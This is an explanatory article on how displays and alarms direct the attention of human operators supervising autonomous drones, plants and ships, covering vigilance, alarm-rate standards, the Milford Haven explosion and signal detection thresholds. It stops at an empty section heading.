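# Directing operator attention on displays for supervising autonomous systems

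## Supervising an autonomous system with limited attention

Many machines now run themselves most of the time while a person, called the operator, supervises them and can intervene. A chemical plant holds its own temperatures and pressures, a drilling ship keeps its position against wind and current, and a delivery drone plans and flies its own route. The operator sees the machine mostly through a display, which is one or more screens with numbers, charts, maps and alerts. Alerts are signals meant to draw the operator's attention. People can look closely at only a small part of a screen at a time, so an item that draws their attention also distracts them from the others. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined versions of this problem since the 1940s.

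The number of machines per person has grown a lot since then. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), a presentation from the delivery company Wing, lists one pilot to 32 aircraft under one set of American rules, one to 100 under another, and one to 50 in Australia.

### From controlling to supervising

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control. In his strict definition, quoted in the reference article *Supervisory control*, one or more operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Closing the loop means repeatedly measuring the state of the process, comparing it with the goal and correcting the difference without waiting for a person. Someone supervising a drone sees the wind speed on a screen instead of correcting for every gust by hand.

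The operator still has to plan, give instructions, watch, diagnose, intervene and learn from what happened. On a good day, nearly all of this work is watching. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes a Flytrex pilot who supervises up to ten delivery drones at his busiest and does not fly any of them. He recalled stepping in when the wind suddenly picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and the drone returned safely.

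The same job is harsher on ships that use dynamic positioning, where a computer holds the vessel in place with the vessel's own propellers and thrusters. The operator has little to do until a sensor or a thruster fails, and may then have very little time to act, for instance when an oil platform starts to drive off towards another one. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, use this case to explain the out-of-the-loop problem. People are bad at taking over from automation that fails because they must first work out what state the system is in, which an operator who had been steering by hand would already know.

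Quiet periods also make operators more likely to miss signals. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and highly motivated, they missed more blips the longer they were on watch. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory using a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for signals over a long period, and researchers call its decline the vigilance decrement. Across many later experiments, at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes. Often the observers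 could still perceive signals as well as before but had become less willing to report them.

It is less certain how well this carries over to a complicated control room. In one experiment that the chapter reviews, people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. Other experiments used between 6 and 36 possible sources of a signal and found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed signals throughout. The chapter does not resolve this conflict. Two other findings probably matter more for display design. People detect signals less accurately when signals are rare, as they are when a machine is very reliable. People also miss brief signals more often than long ones, though making a signal last longer than about four seconds brings no further benefit.

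Even an alert operator can miss a change, sometimes a large one, in a display they are looking at. This is called change blindness, and it is worst when attention is short or something masks the moment of change. Suppose a thruster's power reads 40% when the operator turns to answer the radio and 55% when the operator turns back. The number is legible, but nothing on the display shows that it has changed. People also greatly overestimate how well they notice changes, which makes it hard for them to compensate.

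Van der Kleij and colleagues tested an aid that flags significant changes on 22 students who had no experience of dynamic positioning. The students monitored nine values, such as wind strength, wave height and thruster power, in a series of short scenarios. Midway through a scenario, up to six of the values could start to drift, or one could freeze, and at the end a loud alarm signalled that the participant had to act. Every participant worked both with and without the aid, and both with and without a long interruption. After an interruption, the aid helped participants recover their grasp of the situation. Without an interruption, it raised their workload, the share of mental capacity that the current tasks take up, while giving them information they mostly already had. Experienced operators might react differently, but the experiment gives a first reason to doubt that more information is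 always better.

### What an operator knows, and how to measure it

The "grasp of the situation" that the interrupted students had lost is called situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces its usual definition to the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels. At the first, perception, the operator sees the relevant facts, such as drone 3 reporting a wind of 15 metres per second. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that this is more than the drone can safely handle. At the third, projection, the operator expects the drone to drain its battery and fail to get home. Each level depends on the one below, so missing one value can undermine all three. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits on acquiring situation awareness.

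Experimenters cannot observe attention directly, so they combine several imperfect measures. The simplest are detection rate, the share of events that the operator notices, and detection time, the delay between the start of an event and the response. Both are needed because detection time does not account for missed events. An operator who responds to 15 of 20 wind warnings within three seconds and misses the other five has an excellent detection time but a detection rate of only 75%.

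Eye tracking shows part of what an operator did before responding. A camera records each fixation, a short pause of the eyes on one spot, and the researcher adds up the number and length of fixations on each part of the display. These records are strong evidence of what the operator never looked at but weaker evidence of what the operator took in, because people can look at something and still miss a change in it, which is called change blindness.

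Researchers also ask operators questions to find out what they know. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks questions such as "Which drone has the lowest battery?" or "Which drone will land next?" The researcher then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. Blanking the screens stops the operator from looking up the answers, but the freeze interrupts the task, and researchers cannot freeze a real system such as a chemical plant. They can instead ask questions while the task continues, but a question may draw the operator's attention to the information it asks about.

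Workload usually needs a separate measure, often a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index. When NASA and the aircraft developer Wisk simulated one person overseeing three autonomous aircraft, they measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload together, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*.

### Thirty-two values on one screen

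Even a small research dashboard can give an operator many values to monitor. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface on which one operator oversees four delivery drones. Each drone has eight values, shown with icons, including its horizontal velocity, its battery level and whether its rotors work, for a total of 32. Four is a realistic number of drones for one operator. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone maker Skydio, reports that American regulators have allowed several police departments to have one pilot oversee up to four.

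Assume that the operator needs half a second to look at one value and move on to the next. The half second is an assumption and not a measurement from this dashboard. A full sweep then takes

32 × 0.5 s = 16 s.

Now let something go wrong for five seconds, say a gust that pushes one wind reading above its limit and then dies down. (Five seconds is also how long a highlight lasts in the paper's example of a typical rule, a highlight being a visual change that makes one item stand out.) If the operator sweeps evenly and the gust starts at a random moment, the chance that the operator looks at that reading in time is

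5 s ÷ 16 s ≈ 31%.

The operator never sees it in roughly seven cases out of ten. If the operator picks each next value at random, the chance of looking at it is a little lower, about 27%, because some of the ten available looks are used on values already checked. The chance of noticing it is lower than the chance of looking at it in both cases.

If the operator sweeps the display evenly, any event that lasts 16 seconds or more gets at least one look. Between looks, the operator's knowledge of each value goes out of date, and on average it is eight seconds old. Klößner and colleagues include this effect in their simulated user. When the user looks at an icon, only the belief about that value is updated, and all other beliefs stay the same while the drones keep flying.

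Real operators look at some values more often than others, and they should, because a stopped rotor matters more than the distance to a customer. Suppose the operator spends every other look on one of the four rotor icons. Each rotor then gets a look every 4 seconds, so the operator will always see a rotor fault that lasts five seconds. The other 28 values share the remaining looks, one per second, so each gets a look only every 28 seconds, and the chance of catching the gust drops from 31% to 18%. The operator's total attention stays the same, but more of it goes to the rotors. A display that steers the eye towards the rotors has the same effect, and experiments on the drone dashboard have measured its size.

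### One operator and 76 drones

Commercial drone operators could not do their job by checking every value in turn. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six of Wing's own pilots on the company's delivery interface and simulator. In the busiest condition, each operator had an average of 76 drones in flight. If each drone had eight values to check, there would be 608 values, and one sweep through them would take just over five minutes. The operator would have less than a 2% chance of looking at the right value during a five-second event.

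Wing's operators do not watch individual drones in this way. Wing says that single flights need no human interaction and that the system checks its own health and flags problems. In the evaluation, the operators mainly decided whether to pause further departures, using a map of nearby crewed aircraft, Wing's interface with the drones, a line of weather text and a chat window, spread over two monitors. Each hour-long trial alternated quiet stretches with events: one crewed aircraft approaching, then two, and finally bad weather. Adams and colleagues varied the number of drones and nests, the sites drones depart from. They estimated workload from body sensors on a scale where 60 or more means overload and less than 20 means underload, and asked the operators questions about the situation while the task continued.

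| Condition | Drones in flight (mean) | Estimated workload | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nests, fewer drones | 27 | 28.5 | 92.6% |
| 24 nests, fewer drones | 31 | 29.4 | 92.6% |
| 24 nests, more drones | 76 | 29.2 | 96.3% |

More than twice the drones produced no more workload. The researchers also ran a computer model of the job, using the average number of drones actually in flight in each condition. In the model, the workload *w* of monitoring *n* drones grows with the logarithm of their number:

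*w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*)

where *a* is the workload of a single drone and *r*, which they set to 0.5, governs how fast the total grows. Going from 30 drones to 76 should add about 17% by this formula. The full model put every condition in overload, at 78 and 92 points, far above what the sensors indicated.

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make for worse performance. That conclusion is too strong for a study of six people. All six did the busiest condition second, after an hour of practice with the same kinds of events, and five of them had done worse on the questions the first time. The questions were also rather easy to get right, because the same three recurred throughout and the correct answer to two of them was nearly always "no". The evaluation does support a narrower claim, that when drones operate autonomously, their number is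 a poor guide to how much the operator has to watch.

The eye tracker shows what the operators did watch. Across all trials the map of crewed aircraft received 49% of fixations, Wing's interface 21% and the weather text 3%, with most of the rest falling outside the four displays. (Total looking time divided by the number of fixations comes to about 0.6 seconds each, so the half second assumed for the dashboard is, if anything, a little generous. At 0.6 seconds the chance of catching the gust is about 26%.)

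The operators had trouble with the weather text. In the first session, the experimenters replaced a coded airport report with one that differed only in the time stamp and the wind, which rose from 12 knots to 22 (16012KT to 17022KT). The operators should then have paused deliveries. About two minutes later, four of the six had not noticed the change or had not acted on it, and three still hadn't when they were asked the last question, more than five minutes after the change. Around 30 drones were in the air at the time, and the operators' workload was far below overload.

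All of those operators had the wind speed on their screens. A flashing weather panel would probably have helped more of them notice it, but it would also have drawn their eyes away from the map, where they were watching for crewed aircraft. A designer who wants operators to notice one hazard without missing another has to decide what the display should show, when, and how prominently.

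## What an alarm is and how many a person can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have faced that decision for decades. Their main tool is the alarm, an alert that reports an abnormal condition and requires the operator to respond within a limited time. In older control rooms, every alarm needed its own light, wiring and place on a wall panel, so engineers often had to remove one alarm to add another. Computer control removed that limit from the mid-1980s. Engineers could then create an alarm by typing in a value, and many installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of every measurement's range out of habit. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes an offshore platform with more than 10,000 alarms on some 5,000 measuring points.

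Alarms had become cheap to add, but operators could not attend to more of them. The industry eventually wrote rules for what should trigger an alarm and how many alarms one person should get.

### What counts as an alarm

The rules are in three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and updated in 2016. IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, and BSI's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023) lists the second edition, from 2022, as current. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), insurers and regulators treat ISA-18.2 as accepted good practice and expect companies to meet it as a minimum.

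ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 both define an alarm as a sound or visible signal that indicates to the operator "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response" (reprinted in ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit*, 2022). The consultancy exida's *Alarm Management* page explains what this definition excludes. If a high temperature only makes the computer close a valve or write a line in a log, there is no alarm, because nobody gets a signal. A message meant for a maintenance technician or a manager is not an alarm either, because it does not go to the operator.

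The status message "Pump stopped" usually reports a normal event, since pumps stop whenever a batch is finished. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) advises plants not to present such events as alarms. But if the pump stops when it should be cooling a reactor, the operator has to act quickly, so the plant needs an alarm for that combination of conditions.

A warning that nobody can act on is harder to leave out of the alarms, because it may be about something serious. Suppose a weather service reports lightning near a refinery that has no procedure for it. The report can go on a weather panel, but it is not an alarm, because the operator has no response to make. If the refinery adopts a rule that tanker loading stops during lightning, the same report becomes an alarm.

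The guidance differs a little on what counts as a response. IChemE wants every alarm to lead to a corrective action that resolves it. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also accepts alarms for conditions that need "timely assessment". This test is looser because an operator can always assess something, but HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

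The wind change that most of Wing's operators missed warranted an alarm by either test, because it was abnormal and required a prompt response.

The definition does not settle what to do about a second alarm from the same cause. When a feed pump fails, the flow after it drops, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank. Each drop is abnormal and seems to require a response, but the operator only has to start the spare pump. Someone has to compare the alarms with each other to find such overlaps.

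### Rationalising alarms, step by step

Engineers call this review alarm rationalisation. People from operations, process control, maintenance and safety go through every existing or proposed alarm together, using criteria already set out in the company's "alarm philosophy" document. The aim, according to Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, is the smallest set of alarms that keeps the process safe and running normally.

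Take a tank with liquid flowing in at one end and out at the other. The team is considering an alarm for a high level. Its record might look like this, with the steps roughly in Rockwell Automation's order and invented entries:

| Step | Entry for the high-level alarm |
|---|---|
| Validity | Abnormal, and the operator can act on it |
| Consequence of doing nothing | The tank overflows |
| Likely cause | The outlet valve has stuck shut |
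| Confirmation | The flow meter after the valve reads zero |
| Response | Close the inlet valve |
| Time the operator needs | 6 minutes |
| Priority | High |
| Alarm limit | 80% full |

The team removes duplicate alarms during the validity check. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* includes the question of whether other alarms already indicate the same condition. The team considers the consequence of ignoring the alarm next, because if nothing bad happens, the plant does not need the alarm and the discussion can end.

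Cause and confirmation matter because an alarm reports a measurement, which several faults can produce. A high level reading could come from a stuck valve, too much inflow or a broken level sensor. The operator therefore needs a second reading to tell these causes apart, and the team writes down which reading to use.

The time available decides where the limit can go. Suppose that with the outlet shut the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. The operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, two to find the cause and three to close the inlet valve, six minutes in all. The latest useful limit is then

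100% − (6 min × 2% per min) = 88%.

An alarm limit of 80% gives the operator ten minutes, which leaves four to spare. A limit of 60% would give twenty minutes, but the tank may well pass 60% in normal running, and the operator would then get alarms when nothing is wrong.

The team sets the priority from the consequence and the time available, so that an operator knows which of two alarms to deal with first. Priorities help only if few alarms are high priority. In an engineering dissertation, Hills (2016) compared two companies' alarm records with the standards and found that high priority was used five to six times as often as the standards recommend. The team also assigns the alarm to a class, which, according to ISA, carries certain administrative requirements. For example, a company might require regular testing of every alarm in one class.

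A good alarm still depends on a person. HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical assumption for a well-designed system: the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred, but no lower. If the tank's outlet valve sticks once every two years and the alarm is the only protection, the expected rate of overflows is

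0.5 per year × 0.1 = 0.05 per year,

or one every 20 years. That may be acceptable for a tank of water. For a tank of petrol it probably isn't, and the plant should have a device that shuts the inlet automatically.

Rationalisation is also an ongoing task. ISA warns that a well-performing alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, and asks plants to keep measuring its performance.

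### Alarms that repeat, stay on or arrive together

Even an alarm that passes the review can behave badly once the plant is running. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly in a short time, usually because a measurement hovers near its limit. Suppose the tank's level sensor gives these readings, ten seconds apart:

79.6, 80.3, 79.8, 80.4, 79.7, 80.6, 79.9, 80.2, 79.5.

The level has hardly moved, but it has crossed 80% from below four times, so the operator has had four alarms in 80 seconds. If this went on for an hour, there would be 180.

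The usual remedy is a deadband, a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that clears it. With a deadband of one percentage point, the alarm starts above 80% and clears only below 79%. In the example, the alarm starts at the second reading and stays on because no later reading falls below 79%, so the operator gets one alarm instead of four.

Because of the deadband, the display still shows an alarm at the last reading, 79.5%, although the level is back under its limit. ISA notes this possibility in its definition of an active alarm. With a deadband of ten points, the alarm would stay on until the level fell below 70%, so the level could drop to 72% and climb dangerously again without producing a new sound.

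A delay deals with the same problem by making the computer wait until a reading has stayed beyond the limit for a set time before it gives the alarm. Each excursion above 80% in the example lasts for a single reading, so with a 15-second delay the operator would hear no alarms. The alarm for a real rise would come 15 seconds late. That matters little when the operator has ten minutes to act, but it would be serious in a process that allows only 30 seconds.

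Standing alarms have the opposite fault of staying on for hours or days, often because they belong to equipment that is out of use. A pump under repair has no flow, so its low-flow alarm stays on until the repair is finished. One such alarm is harmless, but when there are many, a new alarm is easy to overlook. *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing*, by an engineer at the automation company ABB, describes sites with so many standing alarms that it takes several screens to show them.

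Plants can remove many standing alarms by suppressing them according to the operating state. For example, the computer can hide a pump's low-flow alarm whenever the pump is meant to be off and restore it when someone starts the pump. Where the computer cannot determine the state, the operator can shelve the alarm, which means hiding it for a fixed period, such as until the end of the shift. The time limit matters because the next operator may not know that the alarm is hidden.

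A consequential alarm results from a fault that another alarm has already signaled, as when a pump fails and a low-pressure alarm follows the pump alarm. These alarms cause the most trouble when a large fault sets off dozens of them, because the operator can miss new information among them. A plant can program its computer to hide the expected consequential alarms for a few minutes after the pump alarm. The computer should hide them only if the pump alarm has appeared, since otherwise the low-pressure alarm may be the operator's only sign of the failure.

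*Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, lists these methods and several others, including suppression by severity. Hills estimated that targeted suppression could remove about 30% of alarms. These methods need more care than a deadband or a delay, which dep ​​end on a single measurement. To suppress alarms by state, the computer has to identify correctly what the plant is doing. ISA treats deadbands and delays as basic alarm design and covers most suppression in a separate report on advanced methods.

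### How many alarms per hour

The standards also limit the total number of alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the EEMUA 191 alarm rates for steady running and for the period after an upset. A briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas human performance group, adds the limit for standing alarms. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 set a similar average rate and also limit how often a plant may have an hour with far too many alarms.

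| What the limit applies to | Recommended limit | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average in steady running | 1 alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day | EEMUA 191 |
| First ten minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 alarms | EEMUA 191 |
| Standing alarms | 9 | EEMUA 191 |
| Average per operator | About 6 an hour, at most about 12 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | Less than about 1% of all hours | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |

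A rough calculation shows why the numbers are so low. If each alarm takes two minutes of the operator's time, including finding the cause, six alarms an hour take 12 minutes, leaving 48 for everything else. Thirty alarms fill the whole hour. Ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset would need 20 minutes of work, so even at a plant that just misses the EEMUA 191 target, the operator has to choose which alarms to deal with first.

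The two-minute figure is an assumption, and real alarms vary widely. ABB fairly calls six alarms an hour a rule of thumb. A count gives the same weight to an alarm the operator can settle in ten seconds and one that needs a long search, and an average can hide ten minutes of overload in an otherwise quiet day.

In engineering, an alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Human Factors 101 cites a count of 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at Esso, or about one every five seconds. Operators cannot investigate alarms at that rate, and Offshore Engineer describes them acknowledging alarms without looking at them.

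### The explosion at Milford Haven

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the official investigation into the accident at the Welsh refinery on Sunday 24 July 1994. That morning a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery. Lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil, and staff shut that unit down. Over the morning they also shut down every unit of the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company except the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

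Staff tried to keep that unit running. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels had closed and stayed closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, into the pipes that lead to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas.

The flare system could not cope with so much liquid. A knock-out drum upstream of the flare was meant to catch liquid so that only gas reached the flame. Liquid broke through at the drum, and the drum's outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached an ignition source some 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The explosion also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn while crews cooled the nearby vessels. The last fire went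 out on Tuesday evening.

The operators had faced a barrage of alarms for those five hours. There were 275 in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to HSE's full investigation report of 1997. That rate, 25 a minute, is 25 times what EEMUA 191 now allows after an upset. An operator who did nothing else could hardly have read them all at one every 2.4 seconds.

HSE concluded that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also found that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, that the plant and instruments were inadequately maintained, and that the refinery had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. HSE did not rank these failures in its summary, so the accident is not proof that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion.

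The false valve signal probably did at least as much damage as the flood of alarms. Operators who trusted every indication on their screens would have believed that liquid was leaving the vessel. No display showed the flow into the vessel next to the flow out of it. That comparison might have exposed the contradiction and explained the alarms, and the operators would have had hours to notice it.

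### Forty million events on eleven ships

The limits on alarm rates come from industries on land, and until recently nobody had checked them against ships on a large scale. Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships, did so in *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), using data from 11 ships that covered over 2,000 days and more than 40 million alarm-related events.

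The forty million events include more than alarms. The logs probably also recorded later changes to each alarm, such as when someone acknowledged it and when it cleared. If the 2,000 days are the total for all the ships, each ship produced about 20,000 events a day, far more than the highest daily alarm count in the study.

MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships, so five at most, met a benchmark of fewer than 30 alarms an hour, which allows five times the average that the standards recommend. Some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, or about 18 every ten minutes. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, nearly eight a second.

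Crews did not seem to know how many alarms they were getting. *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), an earlier Lloyd's Register article about the same data, reports that one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineering officers estimated 22, probably because they had stopped paying attention to most of them. When a researcher watched one cruise ship leave port, the engineer on watch silenced 34 of the 42 alarms the researcher observed, because they were repeating, irrelevant or illogical. In that time, the system recorded 106 alarms. The other 64 had either appeared at the same moment as others or came from alarms the engineer had silenced earlier.

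Silencing an alarm is more dangerous than acknowledging it. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) explains that on these ships an alarm that someone has silenced but not acknowledged cannot sound again. This stops the chattering, but the engineer will hear nothing if the condition gets worse. The habit of silencing alarms is understandable, since crews considered fewer than 10% of them worth acting on. It is a symptom of alarm fatigue, in which people who have heard many alarms that needed no action respond to later ones more slowly, more weakly or not at all. Lloyd's Register links alarm fatigue to three accidents, including the blackout of the cruise ship Viking Sky.

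The alarms also disrupted the crews' sleep. Some ships leave their engine rooms unattended at night so that engineers can rest, and an alarm wakes the engineer on duty. On average, alarms interrupted 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

A few alarms caused much of this, with the ten most frequent on each ship making up nearly 39% of its total on average. Lloyd's Register used this finding on a large cruise ship in service, where researchers and crew looked for the cause of each of the most frequent alarms. They corrected valve installations, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems, without buying new technology. In the first week the number of alarms fell by 21%, equivalent to 101,925 alarms over six months. Further work removed another 121,600, bringing the overall cut to almost half.

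If 101,925 alarms were 21% of the total, the ship had been getting about 485,000 in six months. Subtracting both reductions leaves about 262,000, or some 60 alarms an hour. Even after a very successful pilot, the ship still had twice the benchmark of 30 and ten times the average that EEMUA 191 recommends. The pilot compared the ship only with itself, so a change of route or season could have contributed to the reductions, although a second cruise ship got a 32% reduction in its first seven days with the same approach. Lloyd's Register sells advice on alarm management, which is a reason to want an independent test.

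People who run machinery may still object that removing alarms hides faults, since even an annoying alarm can be correct. If an engine's oil pressure keeps dipping below its limit, a longer alarm delay will make the engine room quieter but leave the engine with too little oil. Lloyd's Register advises crews to repair the process and its instruments before removing alarms or adjusting their settings, because doing so first could mask the underlying problem. Replacing a worn pump stops the alarms by restoring the oil pressure, while replacing a broken sensor stops them and gives the operator a reliable reading.

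Repairs work best on the few alarms that sound all the time. They do much less about floods, because in a flood most of the sensors may be working properly and reporting real consequences of one large fault. A six-month total does not show whether the cruise ship's worst ten minutes improved. To reduce floods, engineers have to suppress the alarms that follow from the original fault. The objection is strongest here, because a computer that hides alarms according to the state of the plant can be wrong about that state. At Milford Haven, a suppression rule that relied on the valve signal would have treated a closed outlet as open and could have hidden the alarm the operators needed. Before engineers use a signal to choose which alarms to hide, they should at least have a second measurement to check it against, such as the flow after the valve.

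## False alarms, missed events and where to set the threshold

Repairing sensors and removing duplicate alarms does not help when the measurement is ambiguous. A pump with a failing bearing vibrates more than a healthy one, but a healthy pump's vibration also varies over time. Wherever an engineer sets the alarm limit, some healthy pumps will exceed it (false alarms) and some failing pumps will stay below it (misses). Moving the limit reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

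### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory describes this trade-off mathematically. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman give the example of someone playing music on a stereo who hears a sound that could be either the phone or the music. If they expect an important call, they will get up at the faintest hint of a ring, and will more often find that the phone wasn't ringing. They have lowered their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they respond, but their hearing hasn't improved.

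For the pumps, imagine one curve that shows how often healthy pumps produce each level of vibration, and another curve for failing pumps. Say that healthy pumps average 2.0 millimetres per second and failing pumps 3.4, and that the readings in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. The two curves overlap a little in the middle. The alarm limit is the threshold, and every check of a pump has one of four outcomes:

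| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | Hit | Miss |
| No fault | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of faults that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks that set one off, which is very different from the share of alarms that are false. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

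*d′* = (3.4 − 2.0) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 4.7.

If both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, *d′* also follows from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. With the alarm limit at 2.7 millimetres per second, the hit rate is 99% and the false-alarm rate 1%, and the formula gives 2.33 + 2.33, or about 4.7 again. A better sensor would raise *d′*. A different alarm limit leaves *d′* as it was and changes only the mix of errors.

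Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that researchers can use the same signal detection measures for a person, a machine or the two working together. They also note that standard signal detection theory simplifies the world by treating every state as either signal or noise. A bearing, for example, wears out gradually, so somebody has to decide when it counts as failing.

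### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in only 1% of fault-free checks sounds excellent. But suppose that a fault is present in only one check out of 1,000. In 100,000 checks there are then 100 faults, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

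Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. An operator who received six of these alarms an hour, about the average that the industrial standards recommend, would get a true one roughly every two hours. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe that the share is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. This happens because faults are rare, so the detector has far more opportunities for false alarms than for hits.

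Raising the alarm limit to about 2.93 millimetres per second lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. With the same sensor, the hit rate falls to about 94%. In 100,000 checks there are 94 hits and 100 false alarms, so about 49% of alarms are true. The operator gets 194 alarms instead of 1,098, and the detector misses six faults instead of one.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how rare faults are and what each outcome is worth. O'Brien and Feldman give the rule for the best threshold in terms of *β*, the height of the fault curve divided by the height of the healthy curve at the threshold:

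*β* = [P(no fault) ÷ P(fault)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] ÷ [V(hit) − V(miss)].

P stands for the probability of a state and V for the value of an outcome. Rare faults and costly false alarms call for a higher threshold, and costly misses for a lower one. For two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold lies

*d′*/2 + (ln *β*) ÷ *d′*

standard deviations above the healthy average. If correct outcomes cost nothing and a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, *β* is 999 ÷ *k* in this example, which gives these results:

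| Alarm limit (mm/s) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true | Best if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 99% | 1% | 9% | 999 false alarms |
| 2.85 | 97% | 0.24% | 29% | 100 false alarms |
| 2.93 | 94% | 0.1% | 49% | 29 false alarms |

If each false alarm takes an operator two minutes, 999 of them take about 33 hours. A pump fire would cost a refinery far more than 33 hours of an operator's wages, so by the formula, the lowest limit in the table, or an even lower one, seems best. According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms.

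The calculation includes the two minutes that a false alarm takes, but it assumes that the operator always has two minutes to spare and will respond to the next alarm as well as to the last.

### The detector and the operator together

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated detector and a person as two imperfect observers of the same process. When the detector gives an alarm, the person may look at the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Sorkin and Woods showed that the usual threshold, chosen to give the detector the best hit and false-alarm rates, is not the best one for the detector and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors. Designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account when they choose the threshold.

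Suppose that the 100,000 pump checks take place in one week, and that the operators have time to investigate 200 alarms. With the limit at 2.7, they get 1,098 alarms. If they pick 200 at random, they find about 18 of the 100 faults, though they would do better if they could tell which alarms look serious. With the limit at 2.93, they get 194 alarms, investigate all of them, and find 94 faults. The detector misses more faults at the higher limit, but the operators find far more. If they had time to investigate all 1,098 alarms, the lower limit would be better, because they would find 99 faults.

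An operator who checks an alarm also adds evidence. If a detector and a person make independent errors, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

*d′*(both) = √(*d′*(detector)² + *d′*(person)²).

O'Brien and Feldman tested how people use such evidence. Participants used four gauges and the advice of an automated expert to judge whether a simulated system was working normally. The gauges together had a *d′* of 1.30, and the researchers varied the expert's *d′* from 0.19 to 2.77. When the expert's *d′* was 1.67, combining the two sources perfectly would give a *d′* of 2.11. Participants became more accurate as the advice improved, in a pattern that ruled out their using only the gauges or only the advice. The researchers could not tell from the data whether participants combined the two sources or followed the better one.

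Operators in a plant will often fall short of the formula's upper limit, because their errors are rarely independent of the detector's. Sorkin and Woods modelled the two sets of errors as partly correlated. For example, if an operator checks a vibration alarm by reading the same broken sensor that triggered it, the check adds no information.

People may also make too little use of the alarm. If 9% of alarms are true, an alarm can raise the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 9%, so the operator should then accept much weaker evidence of a fault than before. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their threshold in the right direction, but by less than they should. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice could help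 them.

### Compliance and reliance

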